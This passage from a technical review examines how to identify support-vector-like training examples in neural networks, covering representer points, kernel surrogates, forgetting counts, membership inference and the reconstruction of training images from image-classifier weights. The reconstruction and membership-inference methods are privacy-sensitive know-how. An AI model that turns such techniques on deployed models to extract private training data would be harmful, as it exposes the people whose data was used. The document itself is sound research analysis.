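Random projection reduces the time and memory needed to compute these similarities. Multiplying every gradient and the weight vector by the same random matrix with $K$ rows reduces each to $K$ numbers while roughly preserving their dot products. The typical error in a dot product is about $1/\sqrt K$ of the product of the two vectors' norms. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used $K=10{,}240$, which makes the error about 1% of that product and lets the CIFAR-10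 gradients fit into 2 gigabytes. On a single GPU, projection cut the time to compute all the similarities for a ResNet-18 from 389 hours to just over one hour.

Projection is better suited to computing similarities than to fitting the multipliers. With 50,000 unknown multipliers and only 10,240 equations, many different sets of multipliers may fit equally well. A common type of solver, which builds up its solution one example at a time, then returns at most 10,240 non-zero multipliers, regardless of the network. Keeping only the last layer's weights has the same effect. A ResNet-18 for ten classes has 5,120 of these weights, so at most about a tenth of the images can be selected as support vectors. A short list of support vectors from a compressed fit could therefore simply be a result of the compression.

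### How Lee and colleagues select DSVs

Lee and colleagues score training images with DeepKKT, their relaxed version of the KKT conditions for ordinary classifiers, and keep the images with the largest $\lambda$ in each class. Their algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ by gradient descent and permanently drops any image whose $\lambda$ falls below zero, whereas a non-negative least-squares solver can bring a dropped image back later.

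Lee and colleagues' stationarity condition uses loss gradients, so the ranking depends on how the solver approaches the solution. For a homogeneous network with two classes, if the mismatch is measured by squared distance and every $\lambda_i$ starts near zero, the first step of gradient descent changes $\lambda_i$ in proportion to $-\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta L_i=k\,s_iq_i$. The product $s_iq_i$ peaks at 0.28, at a margin of about 1.3, and falls to 0.0005 by a margin of 10. Misclassified examples have negative margins, so their $\lambda_i$ decreases. A solver that stops early would therefore rank correctly classified, low-margin images highest, even if the exact solution gave no ranking. This may be why the selected images are informative, though Lee and colleagues' setting is less simple (they report using the $\ell_1$ distance, for example).

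As evidence that the multipliers are informative, Lee and colleagues sum $\lambda$ within each CIFAR-10 class and compare the totals with the network's test accuracy on each class. They call the correlation strong but do not discuss its direction. The analogy with an SVM suggests a negative correlation, because a class with many low-margin examples should have large multipliers and more test errors. With only ten classes, a Pearson correlation must exceed 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level.

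The 2024 preprint and the later text also differ on which images were used. The preprint describes the totals as sums over training samples, while the later text describes computing $\lambda$ "for each test image". The stationarity condition gives no reason for a test image to have a multiplier, since the image played no part in training. And if the multipliers come from labelled test images, they aren't predicting accuracy on unseen data. Even with training images, a fair comparison would include each class's average training margin, which takes far less computation and might predict accuracy just as well.

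### Testing fitted multipliers on a known answer

Membership inference, the task of identifying which images in a pool a network was trained on, is a better test. Only training images contributed to the weights, so they should receive larger multipliers than the other images. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses margin gradients to fit one multiplier to every image in such a pool.

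Their main network is a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 images by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, random crops and flips. The pool holds 80,000 images, including 50,000 from a different source. They discard misclassified images, add a mirrored copy of each remaining one, and split the network's weights into blocks of about 150,000. Within each block, they look for a set of multipliers, one per image, such that the sum of the gradients scaled by these multipliers points in the same direction as the weights. They penalize negative multipliers and reliance on high-margin images. They then combine the blocks so that an image scores highly only if its multiplier is large in many of them. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they use only the last convolutional stages. A run takes 12 to 16 hours on one H200 GPU.

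The table compares the result with LiRA, an attack that trains 256 reference networks to learn how losses differ between training images and other images. It gives the percentage of training images that each method identifies while mistaking 0.01% of other images for training images. In the "Recipe known" setting, the attacker knows how the network was trained, all images come from the same source, and half of them were used for training.

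| Data set | ImpMIA | LiRA | ImpMIA, recipe known | LiRA, recipe known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.76 | 0.55 | 1.48 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.86 | 7.90 | 9.66 | 24.26 |
| CINIC-10 | 5.32 | 2.27 | 3.67 | 7.59 |

CINIC-10 adds ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10's classes. ImpMIA outperforms LiRA when the attacker knows only the weights, but LiRA does better when the attacker can imitate the training. In the weights-only setting, ImpMIA also outperforms LiRA on two other architectures, VGG16 (1.59% against 0.62%) and ResNet50 (1.80% against 1.02%).

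The 2.76% figure means about 690 CIFAR-10 training images were found, with only about five false alarms among 55,000. The result over the whole ranking is less impressive, with an AUC (the probability that a random member outranks a random non-member) of 0.81. Ranking images by the length of their loss gradient gives the same AUC but finds just 0.11% of members at the strict threshold. So the largest multipliers are very informative, and the rest are much less so.

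This is the best evidence so far that fitted multipliers are meaningful in a realistic network. It is a little surprising, because ResNet-18 has batch normalisation and the stationarity condition should fail in most of its layers. Weight decay doesn't explain the signal either, since the score rose slightly, from 2.76% to 2.93%, when Golbari and colleagues trained without it. One possible explanation doesn't depend on the KKT conditions. The final weights are the initial weights plus all the gradient steps, which were computed on training images. If an image's gradient at the end of training still resembles its earlier gradients, that gradient will align with the weights.

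Being in the training set also doesn't make an image a support vector. An SVM would give most training images a multiplier of zero, so the low detection rate is consistent with there being few support vectors, but nobody knows which images are the true ones. The method favours low-margin images by design, through the penalty in the fit and some later rescaling. The rescaling has little effect (without it, the detection rate at zero false positives falls from 1.41% to 1.23%), but because of the penalty, a correlation between multipliers and margins would not be evidence that the method finds support vectors.

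### Representer points

If the last layer's weights have an L2 penalty and training has brought their gradient to zero, a formula gives the multipliers without any fitting. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) use this formula in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* to split any prediction exactly into contributions from the training examples.

Write the class scores as $z(x)=W h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer. With a penalty of $\tfrac\mu2\|W\|^2$, the weight-decay equation for $W$ reads

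$$W=\sum_i\alpha_i\,h(x_i)^\top,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{n\mu}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z(x_i)},$$

and multiplying by $h(x)$ gives

$$z(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\big(h(x_i)\cdot h(x)\big).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a vector with one entry per class. For cross-entropy, the entry for the correct class is one minus its probability, divided by $n\mu$, and the entry for each wrong class is minus that class's probability, divided by $n\mu$. An example therefore raises the score of its own class and lowers the others for any input that resembles it. (If the layer has an offset without a penalty, the offset is simply added to the sum.)

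This worked example has two classes and three training examples. Two examples have label $+1$ and hidden outputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the third has label $-1$ and hidden output $(-2,-2)$. With the logistic loss and $\mu=0.0915$, the stationary weights are $W=(1,1)$. The last two columns of the table are for a new input with $h(x)=(3,-1)$.

| $h(x_i)$ | Label | Margin | $s_i$ | Multiplier $s_i/(3\mu)$ | $h(x_i)\cdot h(x)$ | Contribution |
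|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | $+1$ | 2 | 0.119 | 0.434 | 6 | 2.61 |
| $(0,2)$ | $+1$ | 2 | 0.119 | 0.434 | −2 | −0.87 |
| $(-2,-2)$ | $-1$ | 4 | 0.018 | 0.066 | −4 | 0.26 |

Each contribution is the multiplier times the label times the dot product. The contributions add up to 2.00, which is the score $W\cdot h(x)=3-1$. The second example counts against the prediction even though it has the same label, because it is unlike the new input.

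More than one exact sum can explain the same weights. The weights here also equal $0.5\cdot(2,0)+0.5\cdot(0,2)$, which leaves out the third example. The multipliers in this second version are in the same proportions as those of a hard-margin SVM, which here are 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Both versions give the same score as the classifier on every input, but only the representer version takes its multipliers from the loss that the training minimised.

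Many networks were trained without such a penalty, or stopped training before the gradient reached zero. For these, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer with a penalty so that it reproduces the original network's probabilities instead of the labels. This is a convex problem, and for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 the whole procedure took less than a minute. The multipliers describe this retrained copy rather than the original network. Each is proportional to the difference between the original's probabilities and the copy's on a training image, so it measures how far the penalty has moved the prediction. A different penalty could therefore change the ranking.

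Yeh and colleagues report a correlation of almost 1 between the original network's outputs and the reconstructed ones. Engel and colleagues object to using Pearson correlation to measure faithfulness. Most of the probabilities in this case are near 0 or 1, so a copy that matched only the predicted class would also have a high correlation.

In one example, a ResNet-50 that classifies animal photographs mislabeled 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four pictures were among the training images that most strongly lowered the antelope score. Each of the four shows antelopes but is labeled as another animal, such as zebra or elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the network learned to suppress "antelope" when a larger animal is present. This is plausible, and correcting the four labels and retraining the network could test it.

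They also tested whether the multipliers could help find labelling errors. They flipped 40% of the labels in a data set of cars and horses, trained a logistic regression, and checked images in order of multiplier. This found as many errors as influence functions did, and correcting them led to higher test accuracy. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test input would change if a training example counted slightly more. They take about 267 seconds per CIFAR-10 test image, while representer points take 0.1 seconds after a one-off 7 seconds of retraining. For more than 30% of the test images, the influence functions were zero for every training image.

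The method is fast because it uses only the last hidden layer, but this also limits it. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) contrasts this limitation with influence functions, which use the whole model. If the earlier layers give two quite different pictures the same representation, representer points cannot distinguish their contributions.

### Kernel surrogates

Engel and colleagues keep the idea of splitting a score among training examples but measure similarity with gradients from every layer. For two inputs, they take the gradients of all the class scores, string them together into one long vector per input, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Call this $\kappa(x_i,x)$. They then train a linear classifier on the similarities,

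$$\hat z_c(x)=b_c+\sum_i V_{ci}\,\kappa(x_i,x),$$

with the same training data and labels. The contribution of example $i$ to class $c$ is $V_{ci}\,\kappa(x_i,x)$, plus an equal share of $b_c$.

Without the cosine scaling, the score of a homogeneous network at a KKT point has exactly this form, with the multipliers as coefficients. Here the coefficients are trained afresh, so the surrogate is a second model whose agreement with the network has to be measured. Engel and colleagues measure this with Kendall's $\tau$ on the probability that each model assigns to the correct class. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of test-input pairs that the two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across eight combinations of network and data set, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, so the models rank roughly 85% to 94% of pairs in the same order. The surrogate's test accuracy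 was never more than 2.2 percentage points below the network's.

The choice of similarity matters a good deal, as shown by the values of $\tau$ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT on grammaticality judgements.

| Similarity | ResNet-18 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients from all layers | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| The same, projected to 10,240 numbers | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Gradients summed over classes, projected | 0.41 | 0.72 |
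| Last hidden layer only | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A test with poisoned data shows the weakness of the last layer more clearly. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them all as one class, so that the trained network gives that label to any picture with the square. They then flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were. When they measured similarity with gradients from all layers, they caught every poisoned test image with almost no false alarms. When they used the last hidden layer instead, they caught half of the poisoned images, and fewer than 2% of the images they flagged were poisoned.

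Engel and colleagues found no case in which a few training examples dominated a prediction. The top-ranked images contributed little compared with all the others combined, and the researchers conclude that "the assumption of sparsity in explain-by-example strategies is misguided".

That conclusion may be too broad. They attribute the even spread to the cosine scaling, which stops examples with long gradients from dominating. Their surrogate also trains with cross-entropy, which gives every example at least a small gradient and so doesn't drive any coefficient to zero, whereas an SVM on the same similarities could. Still, their finding is a good reason to check how much of the score the top examples account for before presenting them as the explanation. If the ten largest contributions make up 3% of the total, showing those ten pictures is misleading.

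### Cheaper signals

Sorting the training set by margin, which needs only forward passes, is enough for finding mislabelled or ambiguous pictures. It is also enough when weight decay has brought the network to a stationary point, because the multipliers then follow from the margins. But margins don't reflect overlap between examples. Fifty nearly identical photographs of one hard-to-classify deer would fill the top of the list, while fitting the multipliers would divide a limited total multiplier among them. The fit is worth the extra computation mainly when this kind of redundancy matters.

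Ranking images by margin also assumes that all of them were used in training. In the pools that Golbari and colleagues studied, images very close to the boundary were more likely to be ones that hadn't been. Training images with large multipliers lay slightly further away, because training pushes them back from the boundary.

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, and it needs no labels. With two classes, it ranks correctly classified examples in the same order as the margin, but with more classes the rankings can differ. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 for three classes is almost on a boundary, with a margin of 0.04, while an image with 0.50 for one class and 0.10 for each of five others has a margin of 1.61. Their entropies are 0.78 and 1.50, so entropy wrongly ranks the second image as closer to a boundary. Entropy also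 misses any image that the network confidently misclassifies. It is a reasonable choice for unlabelled data with two classes, but otherwise the gap between the two highest scores is better.

**Forgetting counts** use the history of training rather than the trained network. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) check each example whenever it appears in a training batch and count how often it goes from correctly classified to misclassified. This adds almost no computation, since the network has to classify the batch anyway.

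Some examples are never forgotten once learned. This was true of 91.7% of the MNIST images in all five training runs, but only 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. Forgetting counts had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs that differed only in their random seed, so they reflect the data at least as much as any one network. The most forgotten images look atypical, much as the top support vectors of Boser and colleagues did. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the relabelled images were among the most forgotten, and none were in the never-forgotten group.

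In one experiment, Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 images that a network had forgotten at least once and 5,000 that it had never forgotten, and trained on the two groups in turn. The network lost little accuracy on the never-forgotten images while it trained on the forgettable ones, but it lost much more on the forgettable images while it trained on the others. Training on the hard examples therefore seems to preserve most of the accuracy on the easy ones, much as support vectors determine a boundary that also classifies the other examples. Toneva and colleagues themselves connect this to Soudry and colleagues' theorem.

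A forgetting count is still not a substitute for a margin. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.74 between an example's forgetting count and its average margin at the moments when the network had just forgotten it. Often-forgotten examples are therefore also badly misclassified at those moments, but the correlation does not directly measure margins at the end of training, when an image that the network forgot ten times early on may have a large positive margin.

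The counts also require a log that few people keep and nobody can recover from the final weights. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a later measure, second-split forgetting time, that partly avoids this problem. After normal training ends, one continues training the network on a held-out part of the data and records when it begins to misclassify each of the original examples. This requires only the weights, the original data and some further labelled examples. However, it measures how easily new training makes the network misclassify an example, which may also differ from how close the example was to the boundary.

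## Recovering margin examples from the weights of a small network

Without the training set, both the examples and the multipliers in the stationarity equation are unknown. Haim and colleagues solve for both at once. They start from random inputs and adjust them until the gradients at those inputs, scaled by the multipliers, add up to the weights of a trained two-class network. On small networks, some of these inputs become recognisable copies of training images.

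### Setting up the search

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The unknowns are $m$ candidate inputs $x_i$ and their multipliers $\lambda_i$, and the search minimises

$$\alpha_1\Big\|\theta-\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i y_i\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_i)\Big\|^2+\alpha_2\sum_{i=1}^m\max(0,-\lambda_i)+\alpha_3 P(x_1,\dots,x_m).$$

The first term is the mismatch in the stationarity equation, and the second penalizes negative multipliers. The third represents prior knowledge of the data. For images, it penalizes pixel values outside −1 to 1. Haim and colleagues set the three coefficients to 1, 5 and 1.

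The number of training examples, $n$, is also unknown, so the method uses at least $2n$ candidates, which requires only an upper bound on $n$. Half the candidates are labeled $+1$ and half $-1$, so there are at least $n$ of each, enough for any mix of classes in the training set. The extra candidates don't prevent an exact solution, because each can either have a multiplier of zero, in which case its input can be anything, or duplicate another candidate and share its multiplier. Even a successful run can therefore leave noise and near-duplicates among the genuine examples.

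For the image experiments, they change the penalty to $\max(0,\lambda_{\min}-\lambda_i)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is a small positive number, to encourage more candidates to contribute to the sum. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, drop the penalty and write each multiplier as $a_i^2+\lambda_{\min}$, which cannot be negative.

The ReLU activation makes candidates hard to optimize by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ contains a factor for each hidden unit that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. As a candidate moves, this factor stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative provides no information about which units the candidate should switch on. Haim and colleagues replace the jump with a steep sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-az})$, where $z$ is the unit's input and $a$ is between 10 and 500. They do this only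 when computing gradients, so the network's outputs do not change.

The loss covers stationarity and the signs of the multipliers but leaves out the two KKT conditions that involve the margin, because training brings the weights close to a KKT point only in direction. If the actual weights are $c$ times that point, the smallest margin is $c^k$ instead of 1, and this value can't be measured without the training set. Stationarity can still be used because multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies every gradient by $c^{k-1}$, so the same examples still satisfy the equation, with multipliers $c^{2-k}\lambda_i$. In a three-layer network, doubling the weights makes the margins eight times as large and halves the multipliers.

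Each weight provides one equation. A network for CIFAR-10 images with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about 4.1 million weights, while 500 images and their multipliers contain 1.5 million unknowns. Because there are more equations than unknowns, Haim and colleagues expect the weights to contain enough information to recover the images, although this does not rule out other solutions.

### Twenty points on a circle

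In a two-dimensional example, Haim and colleagues placed 20 points with alternating labels on a circle of radius 1 and trained a three-layer network with 1,000 units per layer until it classified them all correctly. They then ran the search from 100 random candidates, 50 for each class, without the prior term.

Many candidates converged to training points, but others stopped elsewhere. Haim and colleagues removed every candidate with a multiplier below 5. They then went through the rest in random order, removing any within 0.03 of another. This left all 20 training points, with small errors. Evenly spaced points would be 0.31 apart, so the second step would not merge two genuine ones. Neither step uses the training points, but someone has to choose the thresholds. A cutoff of 5 would not transfer to another network because the multipliers depend on the scale of the weights.

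The alternating labels probably make this a favourable case. Each point has neighbours of the opposite class, so all 20 are likely to be on the margin. If most of the points had multipliers of zero, even a perfect search would miss them.

The usual way to generate an input from a classifier is model inversion, which searches for inputs that make the output as high or as low as possible. On the circle, this found only the 7 of the 20 points that were at a local maximum or minimum of the output. A margin example has the weakest correct output in the training set, so it need not be at a local maximum or minimum.

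### Digits and small photographs

For the image experiments, Haim and colleagues trained two networks, each on 500 images. One classified CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles, and the other classified MNIST digits as odd or even. Their test accuracies were 77.6% and 88.0%, respectively. Both networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with biases only in the first layer, and were trained by full-batch gradient descent for a million passes through the data. The first layer's initial weights were much smaller than usual, with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

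They ran the search 100 times on each network, choosing the learning rate, the scale of the initial noise, the steepness $a$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ at random each time. A run of 100,000 steps with 1,000 candidates took about half an hour on one V100 GPU, so the 100 runs for each network took about 50 GPU-hours and produced 100,000 candidates.

Haim and colleagues used the training set to pick the good candidates out of these 100,000. For each training image, they found the candidates that correlated with it most closely, averaged them, and scored the average by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are, with a maximum of 1. They displayed the 45 best pairs, in which the reconstructions are noisy but closely resemble the originals. The experiment therefore shows that the weights contain information about particular training images, but it does not give someone without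 the training set a way to find those images among the candidates.

Buzaglo and colleagues count a match as good if its SSIM is above 0.4. They chose this threshold by eye. Nearly all pairs above it look alike, and so do some below it. They obtained good matches for 40 (8%) of the 500 CIFAR-10 images used to train a two-class network.

The good matches occur for training images on or near the margin. The loss contains no margin condition, so this result tests the theory, and it is the closest thing so far to seeing support vectors in a network. However, many margin images have no good match, so the recovered images show only some of the network's support vectors, selected partly by how easily the search finds them.

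Haim and colleagues also tried two simpler methods on the same networks. The first, model inversion, produced blurry pictures that look like averages of a class, even though they ran it from many starting points. The second was to display the weights of each first-layer unit as an image, which is possible because each unit has one weight per pixel. At most four of the 1,000 units resembled a training image.

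### Departures from the theory

Several of the theorem's requirements mattered little. Haim and colleagues obtained good matches from a network with biases in every hidden layer, from one trained on random batches of 50 images, and from networks trained for 10,000 passes instead of a million. The MNIST network trained for 10,000 passes still misclassified some of its training images.

The small initial weights mattered much more. With ordinary initialisation, Haim and colleagues show results only for 10 and 50 training images, and they are of lower quality. They conjecture that small initial weights speed up convergence to the KKT direction. This may be because much of a large random starting vector could remain after training, and no training image accounts for that part. By a rough calculation for CIFAR-10, the first layer's initial weight vector has length about 45 with the usual random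 initialisation and 0.18 when the weights have a standard deviation of 0.0001.

When Buzaglo and colleagues added weight decay, they could recover training examples from networks with ordinary initialisation. At some decay strengths, these networks yielded many more good matches than networks with small initial weights and no decay. This is partly because, with decay, the stationarity equation holds wherever the gradient of the whole objective is close to zero, as derived earlier. Decay also shrinks any part of the initial weights that the data never affect. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.001, a million steps reduce that part to about 0.005% of its original size. Buzaglo and colleagues also found that suitable decay strengths put more training images on the margin.

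The weight-decay equation also let them replace the classification loss with regression losses. They labelled CIFAR-10 images −1 and 1, trained networks with three such losses, including squared error, and again recovered many training images. A margin has no clear meaning in regression, so they compared the quality of each reconstruction with the training loss on the matching image. Images with a high loss were easier to recover. This agrees with the soft form of complementary slackness, in which poorly fitted examples have the largest multipliers.

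### More than two classes

With more than two classes, Buzaglo and colleagues first tried to solve for a separate multiplier for each wrong class and recovered nothing. They succeeded after keeping only the multiplier for the closest competing class, as in the earlier fit to known training examples. This leaves far fewer unknowns and loses little, because at a KKT point an example usually has at most one competing class at the minimum margin.

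They then trained two networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images each, one with two classes and the other with ten. The ten-class network gave 101 good matches, compared with 40 for the two-class one. They attribute this to networks with more classes having more margin examples. The ten-class network was also much less accurate, at 32% on test images, because it had only 50 training examples per class.

This result is mixed for understanding a classifier. Ten classes have 45 pairwise boundaries, so 101 images average about two per boundary. As the earlier deer and moose example showed, identifying which features matter requires support vectors from both sides of a boundary.

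### Convolutional and symmetric networks

The margin theorems cover convolutional networks, but Haim and colleagues could not make the search work on them. Buzaglo and colleagues succeeded by using weight decay, on a network with one convolutional layer of 32 small filters followed by a fully connected layer of 1,000 units. This network is much closer to the earlier fully connected ones than to a modern image classifier. When they varied the filter width, recovery worked with filters 3 pixels wide and with filters nearly as wide as the 32-pixel image, but it failed completely at some widths in between, and they do not know why.

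Some networks are designed so that certain transformations of the input don't change the output. For example, averaging a network's output over an image and its mirror image gives both the same output. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) points out that the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is then also the same for both images. They are therefore interchangeable in the stationarity equation, so recovering either one should count as a success.

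The search often recovered neither an image nor its transformed copies. Many candidates drifted towards their average instead, so a photograph of a car would become a blurred car facing both ways. Elbaz and colleagues prove that once a candidate is symmetric, gradient descent keeps it symmetric. This explains why a candidate stays at the average but not why it moves there from a random start, and they say the cause of the failure remains unclear.

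They tried two remedies. The first periodically mixes in the asymmetric part of an earlier version of the candidate. The second generates the candidates with an untrained convolutional network and adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels, which favours smooth, natural-looking images. The table shows the average dissimilarity between training images and their matches, where lower is better.

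| Data | Transformations | Training images | Original search | Mixing | Convolutional generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 50 | 0.464 | 0.429 | 0.285 |
| MNIST | 8 | 50 | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 50 | 0.346 | 0.369 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 100 | 0.371 | 0.370 | not reported |

The generator helps a great deal with digits. Mixing makes little difference in most rows, and in one of the two CIFAR-10 rows it makes the matches worse. These experiments used at most 200 training images, but the problem may extend beyond them. An ordinary classifier trained on randomly flipped photographs learns to give similar outputs for an image and its mirror image, so a search on its weights may also produce such blends.

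### High-resolution images through a pretrained network

*Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) recovers photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from trained classifiers. In these classifiers, a large pretrained network converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that summarises its content, and a small network with one hidden layer of 500 units classifies the embedding. Oz and colleagues trained only the small network.

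Each small network was trained on 100 images from either Food-101 (photographs of dishes) or iNaturalist (photographs of animals and plants). Nearly all the two-class models scored above 95% on test images, so they are useful classifiers, unlike most of the models in the earlier experiments. Recovery also did not require excessive training. In one model, the number of recoverable examples levelled off after about 2,000 training steps, while test accuracy was still rising slowly.

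The search recovers embeddings rather than pictures, which is much easier because a photograph of this size has about 150,000 pixel values and its embedding has only 768. To obtain a picture, Oz and colleagues look for an image whose embedding, as computed by the pretrained network, points in nearly the same direction as the recovered one. They ignore the recovered embedding's length because the search often gets it wrong.

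The quality of the picture depends heavily on this second step. For DINO, a pretrained network that learned from unlabelled images, the results often closely resemble the training photographs. For CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, the inversion failed, so Oz and colleagues used a separate image generator. Its pictures look natural but may match the original only in the kind of object they show. For some pretrained networks, even inverting the true embedding of a training photograph gave a visibly different picture. Details such as the antlers on a recovered deer are therefore weak evidence about the small classifier, because they may have come from the inversion or the generator.

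**Choosing candidates without the training set.** Inverting one embedding takes about 30 minutes, so inverting all 25,000 to 50,000 candidates from a model is impractical. For their main results, Oz and colleagues used the true embeddings to choose the best 40. They also developed a method that doesn't need the true embeddings. It groups similar candidates and averages each of the largest groups, because candidates that resemble training examples tend to cluster together.

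For a Food-101 model, 25,000 candidates were sorted into 1,000 groups, and the averages of the 45 largest groups were inverted. Many of the results resembled training photographs. Grouping also produced many good matches for a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the number of groups made little difference above a small minimum. Because grouping selects candidates without the training set, it removes the most serious obstacle to using recovery as an explanation, since the person examining a model may have only its weights. But a large group shows only that the search reached similar answers many times, and confirming that an answer is a training image still requires the training set.

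Recovery works poorly if the small network is a single linear layer, a common choice in practice. Oz and colleagues suspect this is because such a model has too few weights. For two classes, the stationarity equation of a linear classifier fixes only one weighted sum of the embeddings, and a single invented example could match it.

### How far recovery has scaled

The largest training set from which anyone has recovered recognisable images in this way appears to be 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, 50 from each of the hundred classes. Buzaglo and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 10,000 units on these images. Only a few dozen images had good matches, and the best matches were worse than the best from smaller training sets. In the table, "unknowns" means the pixel values and multipliers of the training images.

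| Training set | Images | Weights | Unknowns | Good matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 500 | 4.1 million | 1.5 million | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 500 | 4.1 million | 1.5 million | 101 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 132 million | 15 million | a few dozen |

Too few equations cannot explain the decline, because the largest network has almost nine weights per unknown, compared with fewer than three in the others. A shortage of margin examples does not explain it either. Buzaglo and colleagues found that most of the 5,000 images were on or close to the margin, and they suggest that many more could be recovered. This finding also supports the earlier concern that nearly every training example may be a support vector in a large network.

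The search is a more likely bottleneck. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, ran Haim and colleagues' method on networks trained on 500 images. The loss kept falling, but the reconstructions matched the training images better only at first, and then the matches got worse. Someone without the training set would see only the falling loss and would not know when to stop.

Shen and colleagues split candidates when gradient descent stalls. They replace a candidate $x$ with two copies, $x+\eta v$ and $x-\eta v$, each with half the multiplier, where $\eta$ is a small step. The two shifts cancel to first order, but the loss curves downwards along $v$, so the second-order effect lowers it. They tested splitting on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with 100 training images from each, using a related method that also requires the network's initial weights. Among 25 of the better matches from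 each data set, splitting improved 21 in both cases. Poor matches for CIFAR-10 changed little, so splitting mostly refines images that the search has already nearly found.

None of this recent work uses larger training sets. Shen and colleagues' experiments stop at 500 images. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) shows that recovery improves as a network gets wider, but only for 100 data points. Golbari and colleagues describe this family of methods as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. Their test on a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 images avoided the hardest part of the problem, because they already had a pool of real images and needed to find only the multipliers.

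## Generating support vectors from an ordinary image classifier

Haim and colleagues tried to recover the training images themselves. Lee and colleagues set the easier goal of finding natural-looking images that satisfy a relaxed version of the KKT conditions, whether or not those images were in the training set. This lets them use ordinary networks, including the standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. The relaxation also makes it less certain that the results are support vectors.

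### The DeepKKT conditions

For a trained network with weights $\theta$ and class scores $z_c(x)$, the DeepKKT conditions on candidate images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ are:

- Primal feasibility: $\arg\max_c z_c(x_i)=y_i$. The network classifies every candidate correctly.
- Dual feasibility: $\lambda_i\ge0$. No multiplier is negative.
- Stationarity: $\theta=-\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla_\theta L_i$. The weights are a multiplier-weighted sum of negative loss gradients.
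- Manifold: $x_i\in\mathcal M$, where $\mathcal M$ is the set of images that resemble natural data.

Only dual feasibility is the same as in the SVM. Primal feasibility requires only a positive margin instead of a margin of at least 1, which is sensible because training does not set the smallest margin to 1.

Lee and colleagues arrive at the stationarity condition through the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-q)$, where $q$ is the margin. For a linear classifier, the gradient of this loss is $-y_ix_i$ when the margin is below 1 and zero otherwise. They therefore replace $y_ix_i$ in the SVM's equation with the negative loss gradient, and then replace the hinge loss with cross-entropy. Taken literally, the first replacement fails, because every margin is at least 1 at the hard-margin solution, so every gradient is zero and the equation gives $w=0$. This can be fixed by using a nonzero slope at $q=1$, where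 the hinge loss has a corner and any slope between 0 and −1 is allowed. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because it has no corner and its gradient never quite reaches zero, but it changes the meaning of $\lambda_i$. As shown earlier, the counterpart of an SVM's multiplier is $\lambda_i s_i$.

The manifold condition has no counterpart in SVMs, whose support vectors are realistic because they are training examples. Without it, a search over pixels can produce noise that satisfies the other conditions. There is no known formula for $\mathcal M$, so the method instead requires the other conditions to hold for randomly altered copies of each image too, and penalizes large pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels (the total variation).

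DeepKKT omits complementary slackness, the condition that in an SVM allows only examples with the smallest margin to have positive multipliers. Without it, an image that the network classifies with near certainty can meet all four DeepKKT conditions. Lee and colleagues say they left it out because it would need distances between functions and second-order computation.

This reason is not convincing, because Yu and Wang (2023), in *Generator Born from Classifier*, had already enforced the condition with little extra computation. They add a penalty that is zero when an image's margin lies in a narrow band from $m$ to $m+\delta$ and grows as the margin moves outside it. The penalty depends only on class scores, which the search has to compute anyway. The right value of $m$ depends on the smallest margin in the training set, which is unknown, so they optimise $m$ along with everything else.

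Two features of the method may still keep its images near the margin. First, the classification loss, as the text defines it, stops applying once the network classifies an image correctly, so it does not push confidence any higher. Second, confidently classified images have tiny loss gradients, so they can contribute much to the weights only with very large multipliers. Lee and colleagues' own evidence that complementary slackness holds implicitly is a rise in predictive entropy.

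### The procedure

The search minimises

$$\mathbb E_A\big[L_{\text{stat}}(A(x))+\beta_1L_{\text{primal}}(A(x))\big]+\beta_2L_{\text{tv}}(x)+\beta_3L_{\text{norm}}(x),$$

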